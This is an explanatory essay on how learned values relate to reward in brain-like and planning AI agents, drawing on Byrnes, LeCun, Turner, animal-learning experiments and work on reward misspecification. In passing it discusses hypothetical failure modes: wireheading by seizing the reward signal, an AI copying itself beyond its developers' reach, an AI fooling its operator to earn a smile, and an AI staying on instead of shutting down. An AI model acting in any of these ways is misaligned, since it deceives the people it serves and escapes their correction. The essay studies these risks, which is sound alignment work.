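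Knowledge affects the choice only through things the agent already likes or dislikes, and this is also true of a forecast of high reward. Such a forecast would strongly influence an agent that had come to value reward itself, since that agent would treat every forecast of high reward as good news. It might also try to seize control of the reward signal, which is called wireheading.

Byrnes connects this to a distinction that Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, draws between two ways of using a reward function, which takes in observations and outputs a score. One kind of agent learns to predict the score and plans to make it high. If it discovered that it could alter the function to output a million forever, it would rate that plan highly. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way.

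An "observation-utility agent" feeds the observations it predicts for each plan into its current box and picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose it considers rewiring the box. It predicts that it will see itself opening a case and moving some wires, and the current box gives no points for that. The agent does not count what the rewired box would output afterwards.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent is closer to the observation-utility kind, with the Thought Assessors and the Steering Subsystem together acting as the box that evaluates plans. The comparison is not exact, because reward keeps retraining the Thought Assessors. The box may evaluate the same plan differently next month, but only its current evaluation affects what the agent chooses today.

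### A planner with a hardwired score

LeCun's design is a challenge to the claim that the learned value function does the judging, because in that design a hardwired module also scores states the agent has only imagined. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out the procedure. The cost module scores every state that the world model predicts for a proposed sequence of actions, and the plan's score is the total:

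F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s₁ to s_T are the predicted states, IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC is the output of the trainable critic. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total, carries out the first one or the first few, then plans again. The choice of plan therefore depends on both the hardwired and the learned scores at every step.

Many other planning agents use the critic only once. They add up the rewards that they predict for a fixed number of steps, H, and let the critic estimate everything after that:

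score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H)

If reward arrives at a steady rate, the critic's share of this score is γᴴ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that share is 86 percent when the agent plans H = 15 steps ahead and 37 percent at 100 steps. A higher discount factor increases the critic's share. At γ = 0.999, it is still 90 percent at 100 steps.

In LeCun's version, the critic's share of the total cost does not shrink as the plan gets longer. Suppose the intrinsic cost is 1 at every step, and the intrinsic cost and the critic have equal weight. LeCun's simplest suggestion is to train the critic to predict the intrinsic cost at one later moment. The critic would then add 1 at every step, which is half the total for a plan of any length. LeCun also mentions training it to predict the discounted sum of later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would add 99 at every step, or 99 percent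 of the total.

These are shares of a total, but the choice depends on the difference between plans. The intrinsic cost can decide between two plans that differ only in whether the robot falls over in the next few seconds, but the critic will probably decide if they differ in whether people will still trust the robot next year. LeCun intends this division of labour, since one of the critic's two jobs is to predict long-term outcomes without running the world model for very long.

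To plan further ahead, LeCun's agent would plan in large abstract steps and fill in the details later, so a hundred steps could cover months. But its cost module would then have to score an abstract description of the world, and a rule for recognizing that "the project is going well" is much harder to hardwire than a rule for reading a battery gauge.

In the fast mode of LeCun's agent, a policy module goes straight from what the agent perceives to an action, without using either part of the cost module. LeCun compares this mode to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. The agent can train the policy module to copy the results of earlier planning. Its habits then reflect the critic as it was during that planning.

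### Why the hardwired score depends on learning

The intrinsic cost can score the present from a direct measurement, such as the battery's charge. To score a plan, it needs the charge at the end of the plan, which the world model has to predict. If the world model wrongly predicts that a charger in the next building is working, the intrinsic cost will apply its hardwired rule correctly and still favour a trip to a broken charger.

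That error is about a fact, and the agent will discover it when it gets there. Costs such as LeCun's proposed term for joy in nearby humans pose a harder problem. No sensor measures joy, so the intrinsic cost would have to read it from the agent's learned internal representation of the scene. In the discussion of *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that this representation keeps changing as the agent learns, while the module that reads it must never change. He writes that he is confused about how this is supposed to work.

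Byrnes thinks the brain solves this same translation problem with Thought Assessors. An engineer could copy that solution by training a predictor of joy, but the supposedly hardwired score would then contain a learned part. Byrnes also considers training a classifier on video that people have labelled, then freezing it. Freezing the classifier stops it from drifting, but it can still misclassify scenes unlike those in the videos.

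In LeCun's design, unlike in Byrnes's account of cocaine, an agent might want a drug that it has read about but never taken. If its world model can represent the drug's effect in a form that the hardwired intrinsic cost module can take as input, that module will score the effect as soon as the agent imagines it. The agent could also train its critic this way, because the critic learns from a memory that can store imagined states along with their intrinsic costs. Knowing that value and reward differ could then be enough for the agent to reduce the difference.

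Byrnes's argument therefore depends on a feature of the brain that an engineer might choose not to copy. But it still applies to LeCun's agent where the world model's predictions end or the intrinsic cost cannot be computed from them.

### What an immutable cost protects

LeCun wants an immutable intrinsic cost to prevent behavioural collapse as well as drift, and his point about collapse is sound. If the agent could train its own intrinsic cost to be low, the simplest solution would be to make it zero for everything, and the agent would then have no reason to do anything. A fixed intrinsic cost also gives the critic a stable target to learn from.

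Even with a fixed intrinsic cost, the agent can choose very different plans in different years, because its world model and critic both keep learning.

Even the intrinsic cost is less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests. It is a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

The terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but a module called the configurator sets their weights (u₁, u₂, …) to suit the task. In Meta AI's description, the intrinsic cost can penalise violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. If the configurator set the weight on that penalty to zero, the penalty would remain unchanged but have no effect.

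LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. He prefers to keep such adjustment simple and leave more flexible adjustment to the critic. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal, and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. Making the intrinsic cost immutable prevents learning from changing its basic terms, but to prevent drift in behaviour, the designers would also need some control over the weights, the representation and the critic.

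### Rats that wanted salt at first sight

Brains seem to apply innate standards to predicted outcomes in at least one case, an experiment in which rats suddenly sought out a cue for disgusting salt water. Byrnes uses the same experiment to argue for separate predictors. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared just before a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater was squirted into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

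After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever and the third lever did not increase. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

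A single learned value for the lever cannot explain the first approach. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that ordinary planning has trouble too. A planner could predict that salt would follow the lever, but if it judged strong salt from memory, it would find only bad experiences. An agent that had to learn its reward function from experience would at best be unsure how salt would taste in this new state, but the rats did not act unsure.

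Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this kind of change. Leaving out later rewards, it is:

value now = r + log κ

Here r is the value the animal has learned for the cue, and κ represents its current bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value is r. If r is −1 and a shortage of salt raises κ to 20, the value becomes about +2 without any further learning. The boost has to apply to salt in particular, because the other two levers did not gain value. This fits Byrnes's idea of a separate predictor for saltiness.

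The innate reward for salt also depends on the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings from midbrain dopamine neurons while rats tasted a salty solution. Activity fell below baseline when the rats had enough sodium. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same kind of taste produced peaks larger than the earlier peaks for sugar. We can think of the reward function as a single fixed rule with the sodium level as one of its inputs. The rats' brains evidently applied something like this rule to a taste they only expected.

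The second premise is therefore too simple as a description of the brain. Learned predictors supply the forecast, but innate circuits can reinterpret it according to the body's current state before the animal acts. Byrnes's full model allows for this, since the Steering Subsystem can override the valence guess. If someone changed how the drives combine in an AI built this way, that could immediately change whether it chooses a plan, without retraining.

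It is uncertain how far this extends to plans. The innate circuits could revalue the lever because it predicted the taste of salt, which they can recognise. They can revalue a career in law only through innate signals the person has come to associate with it. The rats were also responding to an object in front of them. Robinson and Berridge cite other studies in which rats newly short of salt did not take actions that would get it until they had tasted it in that state. In some earlier experiments, though, the shortage alone made rats press a lever that had come with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue explains the different results.

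Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* argues that the two kinds of result only seem to contradict each other. It replaces an earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which Byrnes now says contains "lots of mistakes and confusions". The safety argument is mainly about plans for things that are not in front of the agent. For those plans, the studies in which rats had to taste the salt first may be the better guide. In those studies, the old learned value continued to determine the rats' choice until they had a new experience.

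### Is reward what the agent is after?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent may care about something other than reward, or about nothing in particular. Turner thought people were wrong to assume that a trained agent will try to get reward. For example, rewarding a robot for throwing away rubbish may make it more inclined to throw away rubbish, but won't necessarily make it want to press its own reward button.

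Turner wrote mainly about policy-gradient methods that are model-free, meaning that the agent gets no world-model to plan with. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, uses this update:

Δθ = αR ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and θ stands for the parameters that determine it. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. The reward R scales this change, and reverses it if R is negative. R appears only in the update, so the agent need not receive it as an input, and if the designers stop training and delete the reward function, the agent will go on acting just as before.

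Byrnes's agent is different because it has a world-model, makes plans and scores them. Turner accepts that some planning agents pursue reward, and gives AIXI as a theoretical example. For practical systems, he asks whether most of an agent's ability comes from searching directly for reward or from its learned evaluations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a learned evaluation with search, and Turner notes that it still played extremely well with the search turned off.

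Critics draw the opposite lesson from AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations of the game and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Given enough search, every line would reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner, and mistakes in the network's evaluations would not affect the choice of move. These critics see the network as just a store of approximate answers that reduces how far the program has to search, and they expect search and further training to correct it towards the real reward.

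The way Go programs of this type play gives the critics some support. Their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. They give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, and take large risks when they are behind. We would expect this from a program that pursued its reward rather than a rough substitute such as territory. Turner replies that even if the system reliably tries to win, this does not show that it is aiming at the reward signal. It may have learned to aim at winning because winning went with reward in training.

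That reply is correct but does not help much in a board game, where winning and the reward always go together. A more useful objection is that the critics' argument assumes the agent can search enough. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the next ten moves can be played in nearly three million billion ways. AlphaZero looks at a tiny fraction of these and relies on its network for the rest. It also has an exact simulator of the game, including the rule that determines the reward. An agent deciding whether to start a company has no such simulator. It cannot search ahead to the end of the company's life, so much of its judgement will have to come from what it has learned to see as promising.

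The critics also argue that model-free training can produce an agent that tracks reward. A simple network, however, behaves as Turner would expect. If REINFORCE trains it to choose between two levers and only the left one gives reward, it learns to pull the left lever. If the designers then stop the training and move the reward to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one forever.

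If a network with memory receives its past rewards as input, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training, the network can learn to detect the change. After the designers freeze its parameters, it might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and then switch to the other one. The training algorithm had no model of the levers, but it produced an agent that can work out which one gives reward. So we can't infer from Turner's point about the algorithm what an agent trained by it will pursue.

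This seems right, and it limits Turner's conclusion. But the network learned to follow the reward because its training included many switches and its inputs included the rewards. An agent with a different history might learn to pursue something else that had always coincided with reward. The critics accept that the agent may not be corrected, because the correction process may be too slow or may have ended, or the agent may have interfered with it.

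### The philosophers' version of the question

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both trains the value function and defines what an ideal agent should maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) doubts that anything in a human being does both. A training signal has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, whereas an aim should be something the person could recognise as worth achieving, such as discovering the truth or raising happy children.

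One answer, nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals that come from food, sex and injury. This gives the value function a clear training signal. But it implies that people do science and love their children only to get more of these signals, which most people would deny. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal.

De Font-Reaulx associates the main alternative with a 2019 paper by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield. On this view, reward is the achievement of goals that the person has acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture in mathematics. Such a goal is a much more believable aim, but its origin is hard to explain. If people acquire a goal by learning, something other than that goal must have guided the learning, because they didn't have the goal yet.

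De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind aims at basic value rather than at the signals. He compares this with seeing. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but we perceive the distance rather than the pattern of light. Similarly, a sweet taste can be evidence that eating something is good, and that evidence can mislead, as an optical illusion does.

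The proposal has a mathematical form. Let u(s, a, s′) be the basic value of taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes u and receives only a signal, o. Ordinary TD learning, using o as its reward, will still find the correct long-term values under simple conditions, as long as the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

This guarantee fails if the signal is systematically wrong. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. More training will not help, because it brings more of the same misleading evidence.

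De Font-Reaulx agrees with Byrnes that the agent need not aim at the reward signal, but differs in holding that reasoning can revise a value directly. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Byrnes could say that the value of doughnuts has stayed the same, and that the person is now evaluating a different thought, which includes the calories. Both explanations fit the example. One way to test them would be to see whether the person still wants the doughnut less after forgetting about the calories, as they should if the value itself was revised.

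An AI agent that treated its value function as a fallible estimate of something else could suspect that a high score was a mistake and wait for better evidence. An agent that simply acted on the highest score would have no reason to wait, unless it had learned to value caution. A standard TD learner stores only the estimate, with no separate representation of what is being estimated. Designers who want an agent to doubt its own values would have to build in that doubt or find a way to train it.

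### When each side is right

Reward nearly determines which plan the agent chooses when the agent can apply the real reward function to predicted outcomes and can predict far enough ahead to include the outcomes that matter. This is true of a program playing the last few moves of a chess game, and roughly true of LeCun's robot when it is working out how to stay upright. It may also have been true of the salt-deprived rats, for one taste.

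Even without this ability, an agent's choices can come to follow the reward in the long run, if it repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and survives its mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot overrates a short cut by 8 units and corrects half of the error on each trip. After four trips the error is 0.5. The robot's learned value determined its choice on each trip, but anyone who watched it for a month would reasonably say that it was following the reward. Much of the dispute between Turner and the critics comes from this difference in timescale.

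The learned values are most independent of the reward function when a plan is new, its important results lie beyond what the agent can predict, and the agent cannot easily reverse it. An example is Byrnes's case of an AI that copies itself out of its developers' reach, where correction would come too late. The agent has never done this, so no reward has corrected its estimate. Its reward function may also have nothing relevant to score in the short term, since the copying could look like any other file transfer.

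Whether the agent chooses to copy itself depends on which concepts its earlier rewards have attached value to. If its value function gave the plan a very low score, the agent would reject it, even if the plan would bring a great deal of reward. This argument therefore doesn't imply that the agent would want to copy itself.

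## How value becomes attached to the wrong concept

Credit assignment, the process by which a reward changes the value of particular concepts, sometimes changes the value of the wrong ones. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes a date on which she felt butterflies in her stomach and thought she had found true love, but later that evening discovered she was coming down with the flu.

Byrnes, who retells the story, adds that nobody chooses which concept gets the credit. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may end up feeling good about their hard work, or about the lucky underwear they were wearing. Byrnes thinks a fairly dumb algorithm determines this, and he has tried to work out its rules.

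### Credit goes to the active thought

To a first approximation, the credit for a reward goes to whatever thought is active when it arrives. The Thought Assessors would assign credit this way by default, because the active thought is their input. This worked well for the person biting into a new kind of cake, who was thinking about the cake because it was in their mouth.

Learning from innate rewards works less well if the agent is thinking about the wrong thing. In *The technical alignment problem*, a part of his series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes imagines a woman called Tessa punching him in the stomach. Afterwards he might flinch a little whenever he sees her. But if he had mistaken Tessa for her identical twin Jessa, he would flinch at Jessa instead. The learning rule works the same way in both cases, and the error comes from his mistaken belief about who punched him.

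Credit can go only to concepts the agent already has. Someone who has never heard of a certain breed of cat might be delighted to meet one, but can't want one beforehand or plan to find one. A brain-like agent starts with no concepts, so its first rewards have to attach to whatever crude patterns it has learned by then. An AI rewarded for helping its operator may learn to recognise a smile long before it has a concept of what is good for a person.

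Value can also attach to the wrong concept because of timing. Suppose someone is thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. If the brain assigned credit instantly, thoughts of that programme would later make them expect back pain. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by switching to a thought about the punch before it assigns credit, though the programme may still get a little credit. An AI that receives a reward on Tuesday for work it did on Monday would have a similar problem. Under the simple rule, the credit would go to whatever it was thinking about on Tuesday, unless news of the reward reminded it of Monday's work.

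### Some concepts get credit more easily

Unlike the simple rule, rats do not treat all active concepts alike. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. Then they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

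All the rats had experienced the taste, the light and the noise together, so the simple rule would have given credit to all three. Instead, which of these the rats avoided depended on whether they had been shocked or made ill. This would not happen if tastes were just generally easier to learn about, or if illness were just a stronger punishment than shock. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets, and again shock made rats avoid the size while illness made them avoid the taste.

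Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the original experiment had no control groups. This left another possible explanation, because a rat that has recently been ill is wary of any new taste for a while, and a rat that has just had a shock is wary of new lights and sounds. In 1981, Miller and Domjan ruled this out by giving every trained rat both punishments on different days, with only one of them following the cue. After a single pairing, the rats almost completely stopped drinking when a light had come before shock or a taste before illness, but they showed no sign of learning to associate light with illness or taste with shock.

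Adult rats might have learned this bias from experience, since bad food causes illness and rarely causes foot pain. But Gemberling and Domjan found a similar bias in one-day-old rats. These pups could not yet see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of cardboard in place of a light. By Domjan's estimate, fewer than a dozen papers have used the full design, but the controlled versions make a built-in bias the most plausible explanation.

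Byrnes suggests that the brain could produce such a bias through its wiring. If the predictor of nausea receives signals about taste but none about sights and sounds, it can learn to link nausea only to tastes. This restriction makes the predictor less flexible but lets it learn faster, and a predictor that is more accurate by itself isn't necessarily better for the animal as a whole.

Learning from nausea also has to work over longer delays, because bad food can take hours to make an animal ill. A child who eats mushrooms at a restaurant and then gets carsick on a winding road may hate mushrooms for years. Byrnes cites evidence that taste neurons stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire, and proposes that the credit for nausea goes to whichever neurons are still in that state. The bias towards tastes and the ability to learn across long delays seem to be separate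 features, since the one-day-old pups learned to avoid a taste if the illness came at once, but not if it came 30 or 90 minutes later.

An engineer could build in similar restrictions. The hard part would be finding the right concepts to restrict, because the agent learns its own concepts.

### The first good predictor keeps the credit

Byrnes's other refinement is that credit assignment follows a "finders keepers" rule. Once a concept predicts a reward well, little error remains, so later concepts get little credit. He connects this with blocking, the effect that helped inspire the TD error.

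Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured blocking in hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. A three-minute signal came before a brief shock, and rats that expected the shock pressed less. Kamin compared the presses during the signal with those in the three minutes before it:

ratio = presses during / (presses during + presses before)

A ratio of 0.5 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. In the final test, the rats saw only a light.

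| Training before the test | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 times, then both together, 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 times | 0.44 |

The rats in the first two rows all saw the light followed by a shock eight times. But the rats that had already learned about the noise reacted to the light no more than rats that had never seen it followed by a shock.

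Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner later turned Kamin's idea that learning depends on surprise into a formula:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(r − ΣV)

ΔVᵢ is the change in the value of concept i, αᵢ is its learning rate, r is the reward, and ΣV is the sum of the values of all the concepts present. The formula resembles the TD error without the term for the next moment. All the concepts share one error, so they compete for credit.

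Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 whenever it helps its operator. At first it has only the concept "the operator looks pleased", and after many rewards this concept has a value of 1. Then it learns a second concept, "the operator is better off". Both are present the next time it gets a reward, but the predicted reward is already 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the second concept gains no value. The same happens on every later occasion like this one.

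Now suppose the AI had both concepts from the start, each with a learning rate of 0.25. After the first reward, both have a value of 0.25. The total prediction is then 0.5, so the error after the second reward is 0.5 and both values rise to 0.375. With further rewards, each value approaches 0.5.

The two agents make the same prediction in every situation they were trained on. They differ only about plans that separate the two concepts:

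| Plan | "Looks pleased" came first | Both from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Operator looks pleased and is better off | 1 | 1 |
| Operator only looks pleased | 1 | 0.5 |
| Operator is only better off | 0 | 0.5 |

The first agent would fool its operator if that produced a smile, and it assigns no value to helping without one. The second is less extreme, but its value is split evenly only because the learning rates are equal. The formula doesn't identify which concept caused the reward. If the smile were easier to notice and its learning rate were three times as high, "looks pleased" would end up with 0.75 and "better off" with 0.25.

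A crude early concept may not fully block a better one if it predicts the reward badly. If "looks pleased" had reached a value of only 0.8 when the second concept appeared, the two concepts would split the remaining 0.2 equally, ending at 0.9 and 0.1. Kamin likewise found only partial blocking when he stopped the training with the noise early. The danger is greatest when the crude concept predicts the reward almost perfectly in training, which is also when the designers are least likely to notice a problem.

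### What happens to a blocked concept

The rats did notice the light, although Kamin first thought they might not. When he first added it, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, which means they became a little less afraid. They could also learn about the light quickly when it signaled something new. In another experiment, he added the light and left out the shock. After a single trial, these rats were much less afraid of the combination, with a ratio of 0.31, while rats that had heard only the noise without a shock were still at 0.02.

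So an AI could have an excellent concept of its operator's welfare, and use it to make accurate predictions, without giving it any value. The concept would gain value only after a reward that "looks pleased" had failed to predict. If the AI received a reward for something that helped the operator without pleasing them, the error would be 1 and "better off" would immediately gain 0.25. Experiments with rabbits suggest that blocking does no lasting damage to a concept's ability to gain value. Rabbits whose learning about a light had been blocked later learned to respond to it as fast as untrained rabbits.

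The timing of a repair matters. Kamin prevented blocking when he removed the rats' fear of the noise before adding the light, but not when he removed it only after the joint training. Similarly, designers who lowered the value of "looks pleased" after training would not give any value to "better off", and might end up with an agent that cared about neither.

Blocking is well known but can be hard to reproduce. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues report fifteen experiments with rats and mice that failed to find a reliable effect. Most closely followed published procedures, and the last was an exact replication with a large enough sample to detect the published effect. The psychologist Fabian Soto objected that blocking should be weak when both cues involve the same sense, as they did in ten of the fifteen experiments, whereas Kamin had used a noise and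 a light. In their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes and colleagues call for experiments to find out when blocking occurs.

These failures count against the claim that brains reliably follow the finders-keepers rule. They matter less for an AI that uses the Rescorla-Wagner formula, because blocking follows from the formula's arithmetic. It is unknown whether a brain-like AI would use that formula or something with more exceptions.

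People may sometimes show blocking for a more sensible reason. Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite (2022), in *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, contrast the view that the old cue prevents learning with the view that people draw an inference. If peanuts alone make someone ill, and then peanuts with shrimp do too, a careful person would conclude that they can't tell from the second meal whether shrimp makes them ill. A simple value function can't record this uncertainty, since a value of 0 can mean either that a concept is worthless or that it has never had a chance to earn credit.

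### Superstition and misattribution

Superstitions look like the clearest example of credit going to the wrong cause. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner argued that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food came, so it was often doing the same thing the next time food came.

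John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published a different account in 1971. They recorded what the pigeons did throughout the interval between feedings. Movements such as turning came mostly early in the interval, and nearly all the birds pecked towards the end of it. But in the early sessions, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when the food arrived, and pecking took over only in later sessions. If the food had simply strengthened whatever came just before it, the birds should have kept putting their heads in the opening.

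The reanalysis undermines Skinner's explanation and the best-known animal evidence for the simple rule. Pigeons seem to have some inborn behaviors for when they expect food and others for when they know it isn't coming. This doesn't disprove Byrnes's rule, because it is about thoughts rather than movements and he already allows for built-in biases. But if a trained AI does something odd before each reward, accidental credit may not be the explanation.

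Barrett's date is an example of misattribution of arousal. In the most famous experiment on it, which Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron published in 1974, an attractive woman interviewed men on either a swaying footbridge high above a canyon or a low, solid bridge nearby. She offered them her phone number in case they had questions about the study. Among the men who took it, 9 of the 18 from the high bridge called her, compared with 2 of the 16 from the low one. Dutton and Aron thought the men on the high bridge had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

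The men had chosen which bridge to cross, so the high bridge may have attracted bolder men. To check this, Dutton and Aron compared men who had just crossed the high bridge with men who had rested after crossing it. The men who had just crossed were still more likely to call.

The evidence for the idea behind the experiment is mixed. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and reported that those who didn't know why their hearts were racing tended to take on the mood of a cheerful or angry companion. Two follow-up studies in 1979 found instead that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant, even in cheerful company. In a 1983 review, Rainer Reisenzein concluded that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion, but found little support for the theory's stronger claims. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Craig Foster and colleagues found that arousal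 increases attraction, even when people can easily tell what caused the arousal.

That last result suggests that "misattribution" may not be the right word, since the effect doesn't seem to require a mistake about the cause. The result fits Byrnes's simple rule better, because that rule gives credit to whatever the person has in mind, regardless of what they believe about the cause. But most of these experiments measured how people felt shortly afterwards, so they are weak evidence about lasting changes in what people value.

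### How a means becomes an end

Credit can also go to something that did help cause the reward. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter. The plan appealed to him only because it ended with Twitter. After a while, credit assignment attached value to reaching into his pocket, and he began to take out the phone without knowing why.

Byrnes doubts that the brain's algorithms fundamentally distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it for what it leads to. A thought with high valence stays in mind either way. People can often work out which of their desires are means to something else, but this takes some reflection, and they may not be sure.

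Valuing a means is reasonable in itself. The child in the kitchen was right to value opening the cupboard, because a biscuit reliably followed. It becomes a problem when the means no longer leads to the reward, or when the agent can have the means without going on to the reward.

Ordinary TD learning gradually corrects this. Suppose an agent stays at a means that has a value of 1 and receives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, each step reduces the value by 5 percent, so it halves in about 14 steps. In Byrnes's model, however, the means would keep its value until something changed or an innate circuit overrode the prediction. The brain may well have circuits that do this, such as one for boredom, but the designers of an AI would have to remember to include them.

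### Rewards that pay for the means

Designers can also confuse means with ends when they write the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slight confusion can be disastrous. The paper mainly concerns reward functions that an AI learns from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes that she enjoys them will keep serving them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

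The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or go on to the end, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a full round takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state. The round yields a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

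Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives M/20 = 1 for being at the means, instead of −1. A full round then seems to bring in 21, or about 0.40 per step, while staying at the means seems to bring in 1 per step. An agent that maximises this faulty reward will stay at the means forever, where its true average is −1, the worst possible result. A bonus of this size makes the agent stay at the means whenever it would otherwise have to spend more than 19 steps, on average, in the common state.

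To define the confusion in general, Marklund and colleagues write the faulty reward r̂ as a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

The constants c and k only change the scale, and β measures how much value has leaked into the reward. For any fixed amount of leakage, however small, the agent provably ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

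In a longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove the result for ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². With β = 0.1, these bounds mean the common state lasts more than 30 steps on average and the final reward is above 900. Less extreme numbers may also be enough, but in any particular environment of this kind, a small enough leak does no harm.

In practice, the leak may not be small. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that people choose the clip with more reward in it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, the method assumes that people have no preference, but they will prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

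Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people judge it by how good the resulting position is, the method learns the value function (up to a constant) instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 1/50, the agent would then get stuck whenever M was above about 1.02. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. As in the three-state example, the agent cannot often return to the real goal but can stay at the means for any length of time.

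In the paper's most worrying hypothetical example, people want an AI to shut down, but a learned reward function might also reward steps towards shutting down. The AI could then stay on to keep taking those steps. However, Marklund and colleagues have proved their theorem only for the three-state example. They leave a more general version to future work and say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings.

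The discussion so far concerns a fault in the reward function. In Byrnes's phone example, however, the innate reward function was working normally, and the means gained its value through learning. An agent with a good reward function could still make the same mistake if its planner treated value as reward by adding up the value of every state along the way.

LeCun's planner does something close to this, since it adds the critic's forecast to the cost at every step. Suppose its critic had learned the long-run values in the three-state example with the numbers above. Relative to the common state, the means is worth about 18 and the end about 20. For an agent at the means that plans two steps ahead, finishing now scores 20 + 0 = 20, while waiting one step and then finishing scores 18 + 20 = 38. The agent therefore waits, and it never finishes because it gets the same answer each time it plans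 again. A planner that used the critic only for the last state in each plan would finish at once.

Designers can also reward progress without letting the agent collect extra reward by going back and forth. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus for reaching a state does not change which behaviour is best if the agent loses the bonus, with suitable discounting, when it leaves.

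### What makes a concept wrong

Value can become attached to the wrong concept because the learner misidentifies what caused the reward. Flinching at Jessa and feeling lucky in a particular pair of underwear are examples. The learned value function then predicts reward badly in at least some situations. More experience can help if it includes situations where either the real cause or the supposed one occurs without the other.

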